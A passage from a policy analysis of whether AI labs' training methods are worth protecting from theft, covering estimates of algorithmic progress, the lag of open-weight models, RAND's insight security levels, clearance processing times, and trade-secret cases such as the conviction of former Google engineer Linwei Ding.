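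The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. Every serious rival already uses transformers, so a rate measured against 2012 methods probably overstates what a rival would gain from a theft today.

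Some of the measured progress comes from better training data rather than from algorithms in the narrow sense. The 2024 paper could not distinguish better data from better use of the same data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. In small training runs, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight excludes raw datasets but would cover a new technique for filtering them, so only part of the 12-fold gain concerns algorithmic secrets.

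### How much of the progress was public

On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and Google's DeepMind lab published the Chinchilla rule in 2022. Patel and Han used only public material. If Patel and Han's two factors multiply, a developer would have become about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times a year, without stealing anything.

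Outside researchers trying to measure what algorithmic secrets are worth can only test methods they have heard of. Ho and colleagues drew most of their 2024 dataset from about 200 papers. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5, and the gap could reflect better data, little-known innovations or error. These studies don't measure how much progress labs have made in private since they stopped publishing their best work.

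Anthropic released some evidence in late 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's figures on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, though he still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for research. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

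Outsiders had generally assumed higher numbers. If Anthropic needed less than they assumed, its methods are better than they thought, and a rival with fewer chips could do more with those methods. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) concluded in *backslashN's Shortform* that agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters would be harder to enforce. But a reply points out that "most" does not rule out the strongest models having used more. Kaplan's and McCandlish's statements also do not give a yearly rate to compare with the academic estimates.

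OpenAI's figures suggest that progress may have sped up. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the prediction errors of its models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. More computing power also lowers this error, so these figures alone cannot show how much the methods improved. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, which is that OpenAI struggled to scale up its initial training for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research all at once.

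Pretraining loss also doesn't capture the value of secrets about later stages of training. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning after pretraining.

The most relevant evidence is secret. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that Anthropic, at least, believes its rivals do not already know everything important.

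### How far behind the followers are

Nobody can directly observe how long a method stays secret, so researchers usually measure instead how long open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, take to match the scores of closed ones. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this lag is also a rough measure of the American lead.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka counted the days between each open-weight model's release and the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on December 3, when the gap had grown to 93 days. Earlier models had been 71 to 130 days behind at release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's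 Ergo, was 177 days behind on December 3, so Moonshot, the leading Chinese developer, was about three months ahead of Amazon.

Other estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete, and cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate of about four months. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its figure is less favorable to open models than Raschka's.

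The trend in the gap is harder to establish. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that the gap would reach zero on the date in the title. The title was partly a joke, because the average gap across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout. Raschka's estimate of a three-month gap on the day of the forecast, though based on a different index, suggests that Dborin was right not to take the date entirely seriously.

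Benchmark scores may make trailing developers look closer to the frontier than they are. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against comparing models from different periods on a single set of benchmarks. They also claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew wide attention in January 2025, whereas the open models of mid-2026 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic a lot of money.

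Public releases also understate the American labs' lead. Kaplan's charts include three Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 that the company had not released by early December, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 noted in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model was clearly stronger than any Anthropic was selling. Moonshot may have unreleased models too, but an American lead of six months or more in unreleased models is plausible.

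The scores also can't separate a gap in knowledge from the effects of chip supply, training on another model's answers, and past espionage. A Chinese lab that knew every American method but had fewer chips would still trail, and stealing methods would not help it. A lab with worse methods could score nearly as well as an American lab by training its model on the American model's answers. And if Chinese labs have been stealing methods all along, better security would make the gap wider than it has ever been.

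### What a lead is worth

The yearly gain and the length of the lead give a rough value for everything the leader knows and the follower does not:

advantage = (yearly gain)^(lead in years)

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a three-month lead is worth a factor of 3^0.25, or about 1.3, so the leader gets as much from 100 chips as the follower gets from 130. The table shows this multiple for several rates of progress and lengths of lead. The lowest rate is the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues. The nine-month lead allows for about half a year of unreleased work on top of the public gap, and the two-year lead is the kind Aschenbrenner hoped secrecy would produce.

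| Yearly gain | 3-month lead | 9-month lead | 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 1.2 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| 3 times | 1.3 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 3.8 | 36 |

The length of the lead matters more than the dispute over how fast algorithmic efficiency grows each year. A three-month lead is worth having, but a follower could make up for it in other ways, for example by using about 1.3 times as much computing power. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, a follower would need only about ten weeks of ordinary growth to obtain the extra computing power. If algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year instead of threefold, the lead a thief would have to steal to cancel Aschenbrenner's estimated effect of export controls would fall from a full year to about seven months.

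These figures suggest that theft would save the leading Chinese labs months of work. It could save years, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn, only for a country that is years behind, and much of what such a country lacks has probably already been published.

The calculation's main assumption is that the whole lead comes from secret methods and that a thief would get all of them. But part of any lead comes from more chips, better data and more experienced staff, and a spy would probably get only some of the methods. The calculation also assumes that the thief could use the methods immediately, although fitting them into a different system could take months. The figures in the table are therefore probably too high for a single theft.

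Other considerations suggest that secrets may be worth more. A spy who stays in place can keep passing on new methods, which would hold the gap near zero instead of closing it once. Progress is also less steady than the formula assumes. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training computation. While only one lab knew how to do this, its secret was worth far more than a factor of 1.3. If AI research is speeding up, short leads will also be worth more. At a thirtyfold yearly gain, which nobody has measured, a three-month lead would be worth a factor of 2.3.

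### How methods spread without theft

A valuable secret can be short-lived once a product depends on it, as happened with reasoning models. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company hid the model's full chain of reasoning from users and did not publish the training method. But anyone could see that the model worked through a problem before answering, and OpenAI had said that it used reinforcement learning to teach the model to do this. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 130 days later by Raschka's count, with a paper describing its own method. OpenAI had presumably known its method for some time before the preview, so the secret lasted longer than 130 days.

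Competitors can learn from a launch like this which idea is worth pursuing. That may be especially useful for methods that save more at large scale, because they can look unimpressive in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a lab may have to commit a lot of computing power before it can recognize such a method. A competitor that has seen the finished product can take that risk with more confidence.

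Distillation passes on the results of a method without revealing the method. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. If a lab has found a better way to teach mathematical reasoning, for example, the worked solutions its customers receive contain some of the benefit. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. Requiring clearances for researchers and classifying papers would not prevent distillation, because the distiller only needs to be a customer. A lab can limit it by hiding the model's reasoning, blocking suspicious accounts, or keeping the model off the market. However, a developer who copies answers does not learn how to build the next, better model.

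Researchers also carry methods with them when they change jobs. They remember which experiments failed, and that knowledge can save a new employer months even if they take no files. Some departing employees have taken files, and a few of those cases have gone to court.

Publication is slower than it used to be, but it has not stopped. Chinese labs often describe their methods when they release a model, which makes those methods available to everyone, including American labs. The descriptions are incomplete. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none included the full data recipe, which may be the most valuable part if Patel and Han are right. American labs sometimes disclose information for safety reasons. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that OpenAI's loss figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but thought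 the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

Finally, two labs can make the same discovery. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs exponential time in the worst case. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input. OpenAI released its refutation on October 26, according to *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (The New York Times, 2026). Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). If the two labs worked independently, a government order silencing either one would have delayed the result by days or weeks. The progress on code-breaking that three labs reported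 to the US government in 2026 may be a similar case.

A famous conjecture is an easier target than a new training method, because everyone knows exactly what to prove. OpenAI and Anthropic also have comparable models, so the episode is better evidence about secrets between American labs than about secrets kept from China. But Chinese labs have open-weight models only a few months behind the American ones. If AI systems now make many of the discoveries, a secret may last only until a rival's system is good enough to find it too.

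## Expert assessments of what protection would require

A lead of a few months is worth having only if the lab can keep its methods secret for that long. Nobody has tested experimentally how hard this would be, and a lab may never notice that a spy has stolen a method, so most of the evidence is the judgment of security specialists. In July 2026 RAND published what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the first systematic roadmap for protecting algorithmic insights, based largely on such judgments.

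### How RAND gathered its experts' opinions

Twenty specialists took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. Most came from security engineering, security management, hardware security or the study of human spying. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list only one participant whose expertise was AI research.

The participants answered yes or no to whether attackers of various strengths could feasibly use each route to a lab's secrets, and whether a lab could defend against it. The RAND team combined the answers, converted them to a five-point scale, and compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to get "gap scores". For example, if most experts thought a criminal gang could use a route and few thought the proposed defenses would stop it, those defenses were too weak and the team revised them. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes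 each, searched the literature for past thefts, and asked participants and attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to comment on a draft.

A score built from yes-or-no answers measures how many experts considered an attack feasible, not how easy the attack would be. A route that all twenty experts considered barely feasible would score higher than one that twelve considered trivial and eight considered impossible. The report refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers compartmentalization and contains no scores, so outsiders cannot see how close the votes were.

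### How methods leak

The team identified 44 routes by which a lab could lose a method and sorted them into nine groups. Four groups cover breaking into computer systems by running malicious code, misusing someone's login, defeating access controls, or bypassing them. The other five cover human intelligence, surveillance and interception, physical intrusion, suppliers, and weaknesses specific to AI systems. RAND's earlier report on model weights described 38 of the routes. Five of the six new ones depend on what people see, overhear, remember or let slip.

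The participants rated human routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. These routes mostly depend on mistakes by the defender, such as a researcher saying too much at a conference, so the attacker needs little skill. AI researchers also work in a culture that values openness, and many work in homes, airports and shared offices where strangers can see their screens.

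Some leaks might come from AI systems rather than people. A lab's internal coding assistant may have access to far more of the company's code than the employee using it, and could show the employee material they don't have permission to see.

### The five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISLs), each meant to stop one class of attacker. The levels are cumulative, and they add to suitable protection for the lab's model weights. A lab could, for example, protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 if it thought spies mostly wanted the weights.

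| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Basic company security, with monitoring for intrusions |
| 2 | One professional hacker with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing by need to know, encrypted devices, security training, exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a disgruntled employee | Secrecy labels, code-named compartments, screening of new staff, monitoring of unusual behavior, no personal devices |
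| 4 | A state-backed team of 100 with a year and up to $10 million | Systems cut off from the internet, separate encryption for each compartment, two-person access, shielded rooms, searches at exits, travel approval |
| 5 | A state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion | Security clearances or an equivalent, staff confined to one compartment, no remote work, possibly housing on site |

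The most capable states can run operations of the fourth class more than 100 times a year but reserve the fifth class for a handful of targets.

RAND's team thinks many frontier labs may already meet levels 1 and 2, which cost little and barely disrupt work. Level 3 is within the range of what careful defense contractors do, though staff would notice it. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a lab operates. The team becomes less confident as the levels rise. It writes that a lab at level 1 "can likely thwart" amateurs, but that a lab at level 5 only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations.

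Compartmentalization is central to protecting a lab's methods because they cannot be locked in one place. If each team knows only its own part, a thief who breaks into one team's systems or recruits one of its members gets only that part, and fewer people know everything. Compartmentalization is particularly hard to apply to AI research because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

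Levels 4 and 5 may require government help, partly because a company cannot issue security clearances. Level 5 also calls for rooms that meet the intelligence agencies' standard for their most sensitive facilities, which can take years to build and accredit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise any lab that might need such protection to start planning now.

Because the levels are cumulative, a law that required only clearances would provide much less protection than the word "clearance" suggests. It would add one level 5 measure to a lab that might otherwise still be at level 2, and an attacker could avoid the cleared staff and break into a laptop.

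### One technique at four levels

Suppose a lab invents a way to train models with much less computing power. The technique exists in code, in a written description, and in the memories of the ten people who developed it. A researcher on another team, who chooses the lab's training data, needs to know how well the technique works with different kinds of text. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider a similar case at each of their levels.

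At level 2, only the ten people can open the code, and their laptops are encrypted. The data researcher asks her manager, who asks the head of the other team, who sends her a summary without the full recipe. Managers use their discretion to decide who needs to know what, because no software controls this. The ten have had some security training, but they can work from home, travel freely and use their own judgment about what to tell colleagues.

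At Level 3, the technique has a code name that reveals nothing about it, and each of the ten signs a nondisclosure agreement for that code name. The written description has a secrecy label and a watermark, and nobody may leave a copy on a desk. Company software restricts copying and monitors for odd behavior, such as a sudden interest in other teams' files. The data researcher still gets her summary, but one of the ten must remove anything that reveals the recipe, the person responsible for the compartment must approve it, and the system logs the transfer.

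At level 4, the team works on machines with no internet connection and can no longer use an AI coding assistant run by another company. No one can access the most sensitive material alone. Two people must approve the data researcher's summary. Her copy contains a hidden marker that would identify her if it leaked, and her computer restricts what she can do with anything she writes from it. The ten discuss the most sensitive details only in a soundproof room. They are searched on their way out, need permission to travel abroad, and must tell the company about relationships that someone could use to pressure them. The company reviews any of their papers and blog posts that might touch on sensitive work.

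At level 5, the ten work in a separate secure building, and the data researcher does not know who they are. She sends her question through an office whose staff may handle the request but not its technical content. Two members of the team write an answer, a security officer checks it, and two people carry it over on a storage device. RAND does not estimate how long this takes, but a question that a chat message could once have settled now involves at least four other people. The ten cannot work from home and may have to live on or near the site. They all need clearances from the same country, so a foreign member of the team could lose access to a technique they helped invent.

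That person would still remember the technique. Each higher security level protects the code and the document much better than the one below it, because computers and locked doors can enforce the protection. Protecting what the ten people remember depends mostly on restricting their lives, and most of those restrictions end when a person resigns. The law can punish a former employee who passes the technique on, but only if somebody finds out.

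### Where the experts disagreed

The participants largely agreed about levels 1 and 2, and about the importance of compartmentalization and of watching for disloyal insiders. They disagreed about expensive physical measures such as soundproofing and electromagnetic shielding. Some participants from ordinary cybersecurity doubted these were worth the money, while most from the intelligence world considered them essential against a state. Either group could be right, because intelligence officers have seen attacks that most companies have not, but they are also recommending their own profession's methods.

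The measures that would most damage productivity were highly controversial, though the two sides mostly accepted each other's facts. Supporters of strict security admitted that it would greatly reduce productivity, and those who worried about this admitted that weaker measures would not stop a state. They disagreed about whether a lab's methods were valuable enough to justify strict security. More security research would not settle that, because the answer depends on how valuable the particular method is. If a three-month lead is worth about as much as 30 percent more computing power, level 5 seems hard to justify for routine improvements. It is easier to justify for a rare breakthrough or a technique that would help someone build a weapon.

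Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that choice to the labs. They do not estimate the cost of any level or rank the measures within a level. They also assume that a lab can tell which of its ideas are sensitive, although some valuable methods look unimpressive until someone tries them at large scale.

My main reservation about the levels themselves would be that nobody has tested them.

The twenty participants were experienced, but they were estimating what would stop attacks that mostly happen in secret, and no AI company is known to have built some of the defenses they considered. They met in May 2025, when AI systems did much less of the labs' research than they do now.

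### The AI 2027 security forecast

Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) attaches dates to the levels. It accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. The forecast predates RAND's levels for methods, so Dean adapted the earlier levels for weights. To reach a given level, a lab must have a 95 percent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from taking more than one kilobyte (about 170 words) of the ten most valuable kilobytes of discoveries from the past month.

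Dean expected the leading American lab to be at level 2 for its methods and level 3 for its weights in December 2026. About 2,000 employees would have access to important recent methods, and 20 of them would be leaking to China. As AI took over more of the research, the lab would cut the number of people with access to 100 by the end of 2027. The lab reaches level 5 in December 2027 in Dean's table, but in 2028 in the text. Both dates depend on government help and "superhuman AI surveillance" of the remaining staff.

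The figure of 20 spies is an assumption. Dean starts with 0.5 percent of these employees compromised in 2024, which the forecast calls roughly consistent with the Manhattan Project, and doubles the rate to 1 percent by 2026 as national security attention grows. Some of the forecast's other numbers draw on polls at AI security workshops. In one poll, 17 of 27 people agreed that no company would successfully protect its weights at level 5 without government assistance and either a legal requirement or strong incentives. In another, about ten people gave an average probability of 51 percent that a US government project with 200 top researchers would contain at least one spy or coerced person, even if the government selected the researchers to avoid this.

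That last estimate helps explain why RAND's experts put so much weight on small compartments. If every researcher is equally likely to be compromised, independently of the others, a 51 percent chance among 200 people implies about 0.36 percent for each person. The chance of at least one spy is then about 3.5 percent in a team of ten and over 99.9 percent in a group of 2,000. With Dean's higher rate of 1 percent per person, it is about 10 percent for the team of ten. The figures for the team of ten are too low if a foreign service knows who its members are, because the service would concentrate on them.

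Outsiders cannot check directly whether the leading lab is now at level 2, but two incidents in 2026 give some clues. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) reports that in late March Anthropic accidentally exposed about 3,000 files and, separately, released the code that coordinates Claude Code, its programming tool. RAND's definition of an insight covers code of this kind. An amateur could have read it, which fits Dean's low estimate. But customers install Claude Code on their own computers, so Anthropic may well guard its training methods more carefully.

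Dean seems to have been too pessimistic about how much effort American labs and the government would put into security. Dean forecast that the labs were unlikely to change their office and staff security significantly through 2026, but Anthropic has since expanded its counterintelligence team and OpenAI has introduced strict compartments. The government began offering help in June 2026, whereas in the scenario it steps in after China steals a model's weights in early 2027. Dean also expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national project around mid-2026, but Moonshot was still releasing its own open-weight models in November. It is too early to judge the forecasts of the theft and of level 5, which are for 2027 and later.

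### What the labs say about their own protection

In April 2023 an intruder got into an online forum for OpenAI employees and took details of the company's technology from their discussions, according to Tech.co's *Why Did OpenAI Keep Its 2023 Hack Secret From The Public?* OpenAI did not announce the breach at the time because it did not think national security was at risk.

OpenAI later adopted a form of compartmentalization called "information tenting". While the company was developing o1, its first reasoning model, only employees with access to the project could discuss it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that OpenAI develops sensitive projects on isolated, offline systems and that the rules have slowed collaboration. Some employees found the rules almost impossible to work with, according to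 Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. SiliconANGLE (2025) relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had also tightened staff vetting and sped up these changes after DeepSeek released its reasoning model. OpenAI says it was not responding to any specific incident.

RAND places code-named projects at security level 3 and offline systems at level 4, but a lab that has adopted a few of a level's measures has not necessarily reached that level. Tenting, which limits knowledge of a project to selected staff, could not protect the idea behind OpenAI's o1 once the product was on sale, and DeepSeek had a comparable model within months.

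Anthropic has been unusually explicit about which threats it does not try to stop. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, quotes a version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises for increasingly capable models. The policy covered theft by criminals, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but considered "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope. Anthropic may have changed the policy since, and the passage is about weights. But methods are harder to guard than weights, so a lab that does not promise to protect its weights from an employee working for a foreign state probably cannot protect its methods from one.

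### How long a clearance takes

Government vetting is the obvious remedy for that weakness, but researchers cannot apply for it on their own. According to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained* (2026), a federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor them. A lab without government contracts would therefore need some new arrangement to get its researchers vetted.

An applicant for a job at an intelligence agency first gets a conditional offer and fills in a long form about their life. The agency then checks credit and government records and investigates the applicant's background. Some agencies also require a polygraph test or a psychological examination. Agencies look for conflicting loyalties to other countries and for anything that could be used for blackmail. The process takes nine to twelve months on average, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance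 Process*.

Defense contractors wait a little less, averaging 243 days for a new Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one, according to the latest figures reported by the job site ClearanceJobs. The Top Secret average is made up of 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to reach a decision. Earlier in 2026, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reported 227 and 156 days, but those figures covered only the fastest 90 percent of cases, so the process has not necessarily become slower.

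Other official figures are lower because they measure different things. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that investigation times for the most sensitive positions have fallen from 157 days to 60, but that figure excludes the slowest tenth of cases and the time needed for a decision. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* cites a government-wide figure of 205 days for the whole Top Secret process.

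Officials at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which conducts most of the investigations, said in June 2026 that AI was cutting background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026: *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). One official said the AI makes "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. Average times for the whole process do not yet show a comparable improvement.

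Vetting AI researchers would probably not overwhelm the security clearance system. If three labs each had 2,000 people to clear, the 6,000 new cases would add about 4 percent to the agency's backlog of 152,000. The government could also process their cases first, or let them start work after a preliminary check, as about 80 percent of people going through federal vetting already do.

Delay is a bigger problem, because a new employee who waits eight months for a clearance to join a project may find that a Chinese lab has published the method in the meantime. The people who invented the method also know the secret before anyone has vetted them. Unless the government had cleared them in advance, their employer would have to let them continue without clearances or stop the work for most of a year.

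## Trade-secret prosecutions and lawsuits over AI methods

Stealing trade secrets is already a federal crime, whether or not the thief has a security clearance. Prosecutors and companies have brought several cases over AI technology and the hardware behind it. The court filings are the most detailed public evidence of how employees take secrets. Readers can also use them to consider, case by case, whether classification would have worked better.

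### What prosecutors must prove

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes, the less serious of which is theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832). Prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly took, copied, passed on or received a trade secret without permission, intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and knew or intended that this would harm the owner. The secret must relate to a product or service sold, or meant for sale, across state or national borders. Each count carries up to ten years in prison.

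Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) carries up to 15 years in prison and a fine of $5 million. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, its agent, or an "instrumentality", roughly an organization that the government controls. They need not prove economic benefit or intent to harm the owner.

Both crimes cover someone who "communicated" or "conveyed" a secret, even without stealing a file, so an engineer who explained a former employer's training method to a new employer could in principle go to prison. But prosecutors would have to prove what the engineer said, usually without a record of the conversation.

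### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

The best-documented AI case involves Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whose arrest Aschenbrenner cited in 2024 as evidence of Chinese espionage. The account of his conduct comes mainly from the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which gives the prosecution's version.

Ding joined Google in 2019 to write software that helps graphics processors (GPUs), chips widely used to train AI, run efficiently in its data centers. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about those data centers. From May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023, he copied material from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded the PDFs to a personal Google Cloud account. This method helped him avoid immediate detection.

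Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young company in Beijing, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent the following winter in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software that manages large clusters of AI chips. A document he later circulated to colleagues mentioned their experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

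Google took more than 19 months to discover the first uploads. On December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more files from China to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he had only wanted evidence of his own work, and on December 8 he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the more than 1,000 files he had uploaded earlier. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on December 26, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement.

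Around December 29, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It searched his network history only after that, and found the uploads. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

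Google restricted these documents to staff who needed them for their work, logged file transfers, and automatically limited network access for employees who traveled to China. It also had an alert for anyone whose badge and network login appeared in different places. Despite these safeguards, the evidence against Ding was in Google's logs for more than a year and a half without anyone connecting it.

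### What the files contained

The seven categories of trade secrets in the indictment covered hardware and the software that runs it, not methods for training models. Four concerned hardware: the internal design of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs; the machines and systems built from them; its GPU machines; and a component of a network card that moves data quickly between computers. The other three concerned software for the TPUs, the GPUs and the network card.

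The hardware designs fall outside RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight. The software comes closer because it could help a company train models more efficiently, but a competitor would not have learned from it what network to build or how to train it. The case therefore shows that an employee can take a lab's technical documents, but it is much weaker evidence about the theft of training methods.

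Figures for the amount of material involved depend on what is counted. The government said Ding had transferred 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The verdict announcement refers to more than 2,000 pages, and the jury considered just over 100 documents.

### The verdict and the partial acquittal

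Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each crime for each category of secret.

Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage counts because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria refused. He wrote that Section 1831 has no such requirement, despite the word "espionage" in its title, Courthouse News reported. But he also said that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if a different country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Earlier espionage investigations of Chinese-born scientists had raised the same suspicion.

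At trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyer argued that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). The jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

On August 20, less than seven months after the verdict, Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions and upheld the seven for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The problem was that prosecutors had told the jury Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he hoped to work with Chinese state bodies dated from the autumn of 2023 and later. That evidence included his application to a government talent program in Shanghai, in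 which he promised to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level".

Judge Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. Chhabria wrote that by late 2023 Ding had formed only an intent to "make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

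Prosecutors might have avoided this problem by treating Ding's download of the files to his own computer in December 2023 as a separate theft, since he was already seeking Chinese government support by then. But Chhabria concluded that they had never presented it to the jury that way. Ding's lawyer said at a hearing that prosecutors could have fixed the defect "with a few sentences". The acquittal therefore shows that section 1831 is badly suited to cases where an employee copies files first and looks for a buyer later, but not that it is unusable against people like Ding.

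On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The defense had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

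In October, without waiting for the appeal, the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Sanctions don't require a jury or proof beyond a reasonable doubt, so the government can use them where a prosecution has failed or where the people involved are out of reach.

### Other prosecutions and lawsuits

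An older Google case involved AI for self-driving cars. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on that program who later became an Uber executive, faced 33 counts and pleaded guilty to one. He received an 18-month sentence, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

Chenguang Gong's case is a useful comparison, although it did not involve AI, because his employer developed technology for the US government to detect missile launches and help fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China, transferred more than 3,600 files from the company, a research firm near Los Angeles. He pleaded guilty to one count of ordinary trade-secret theft and received 46 months in prison, according to the Justice Department. That is almost four times Ding's sentence, so a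 court can punish a theft that affects national security quite heavily without an espionage conviction.

Sentences can also be very light. An Israeli citizen working in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor design data and was sentenced to time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

Civil suits have dealt more directly with AI methods. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer on its Grok models. xAI alleged that Li had copied confidential files to a personal device around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI. A federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

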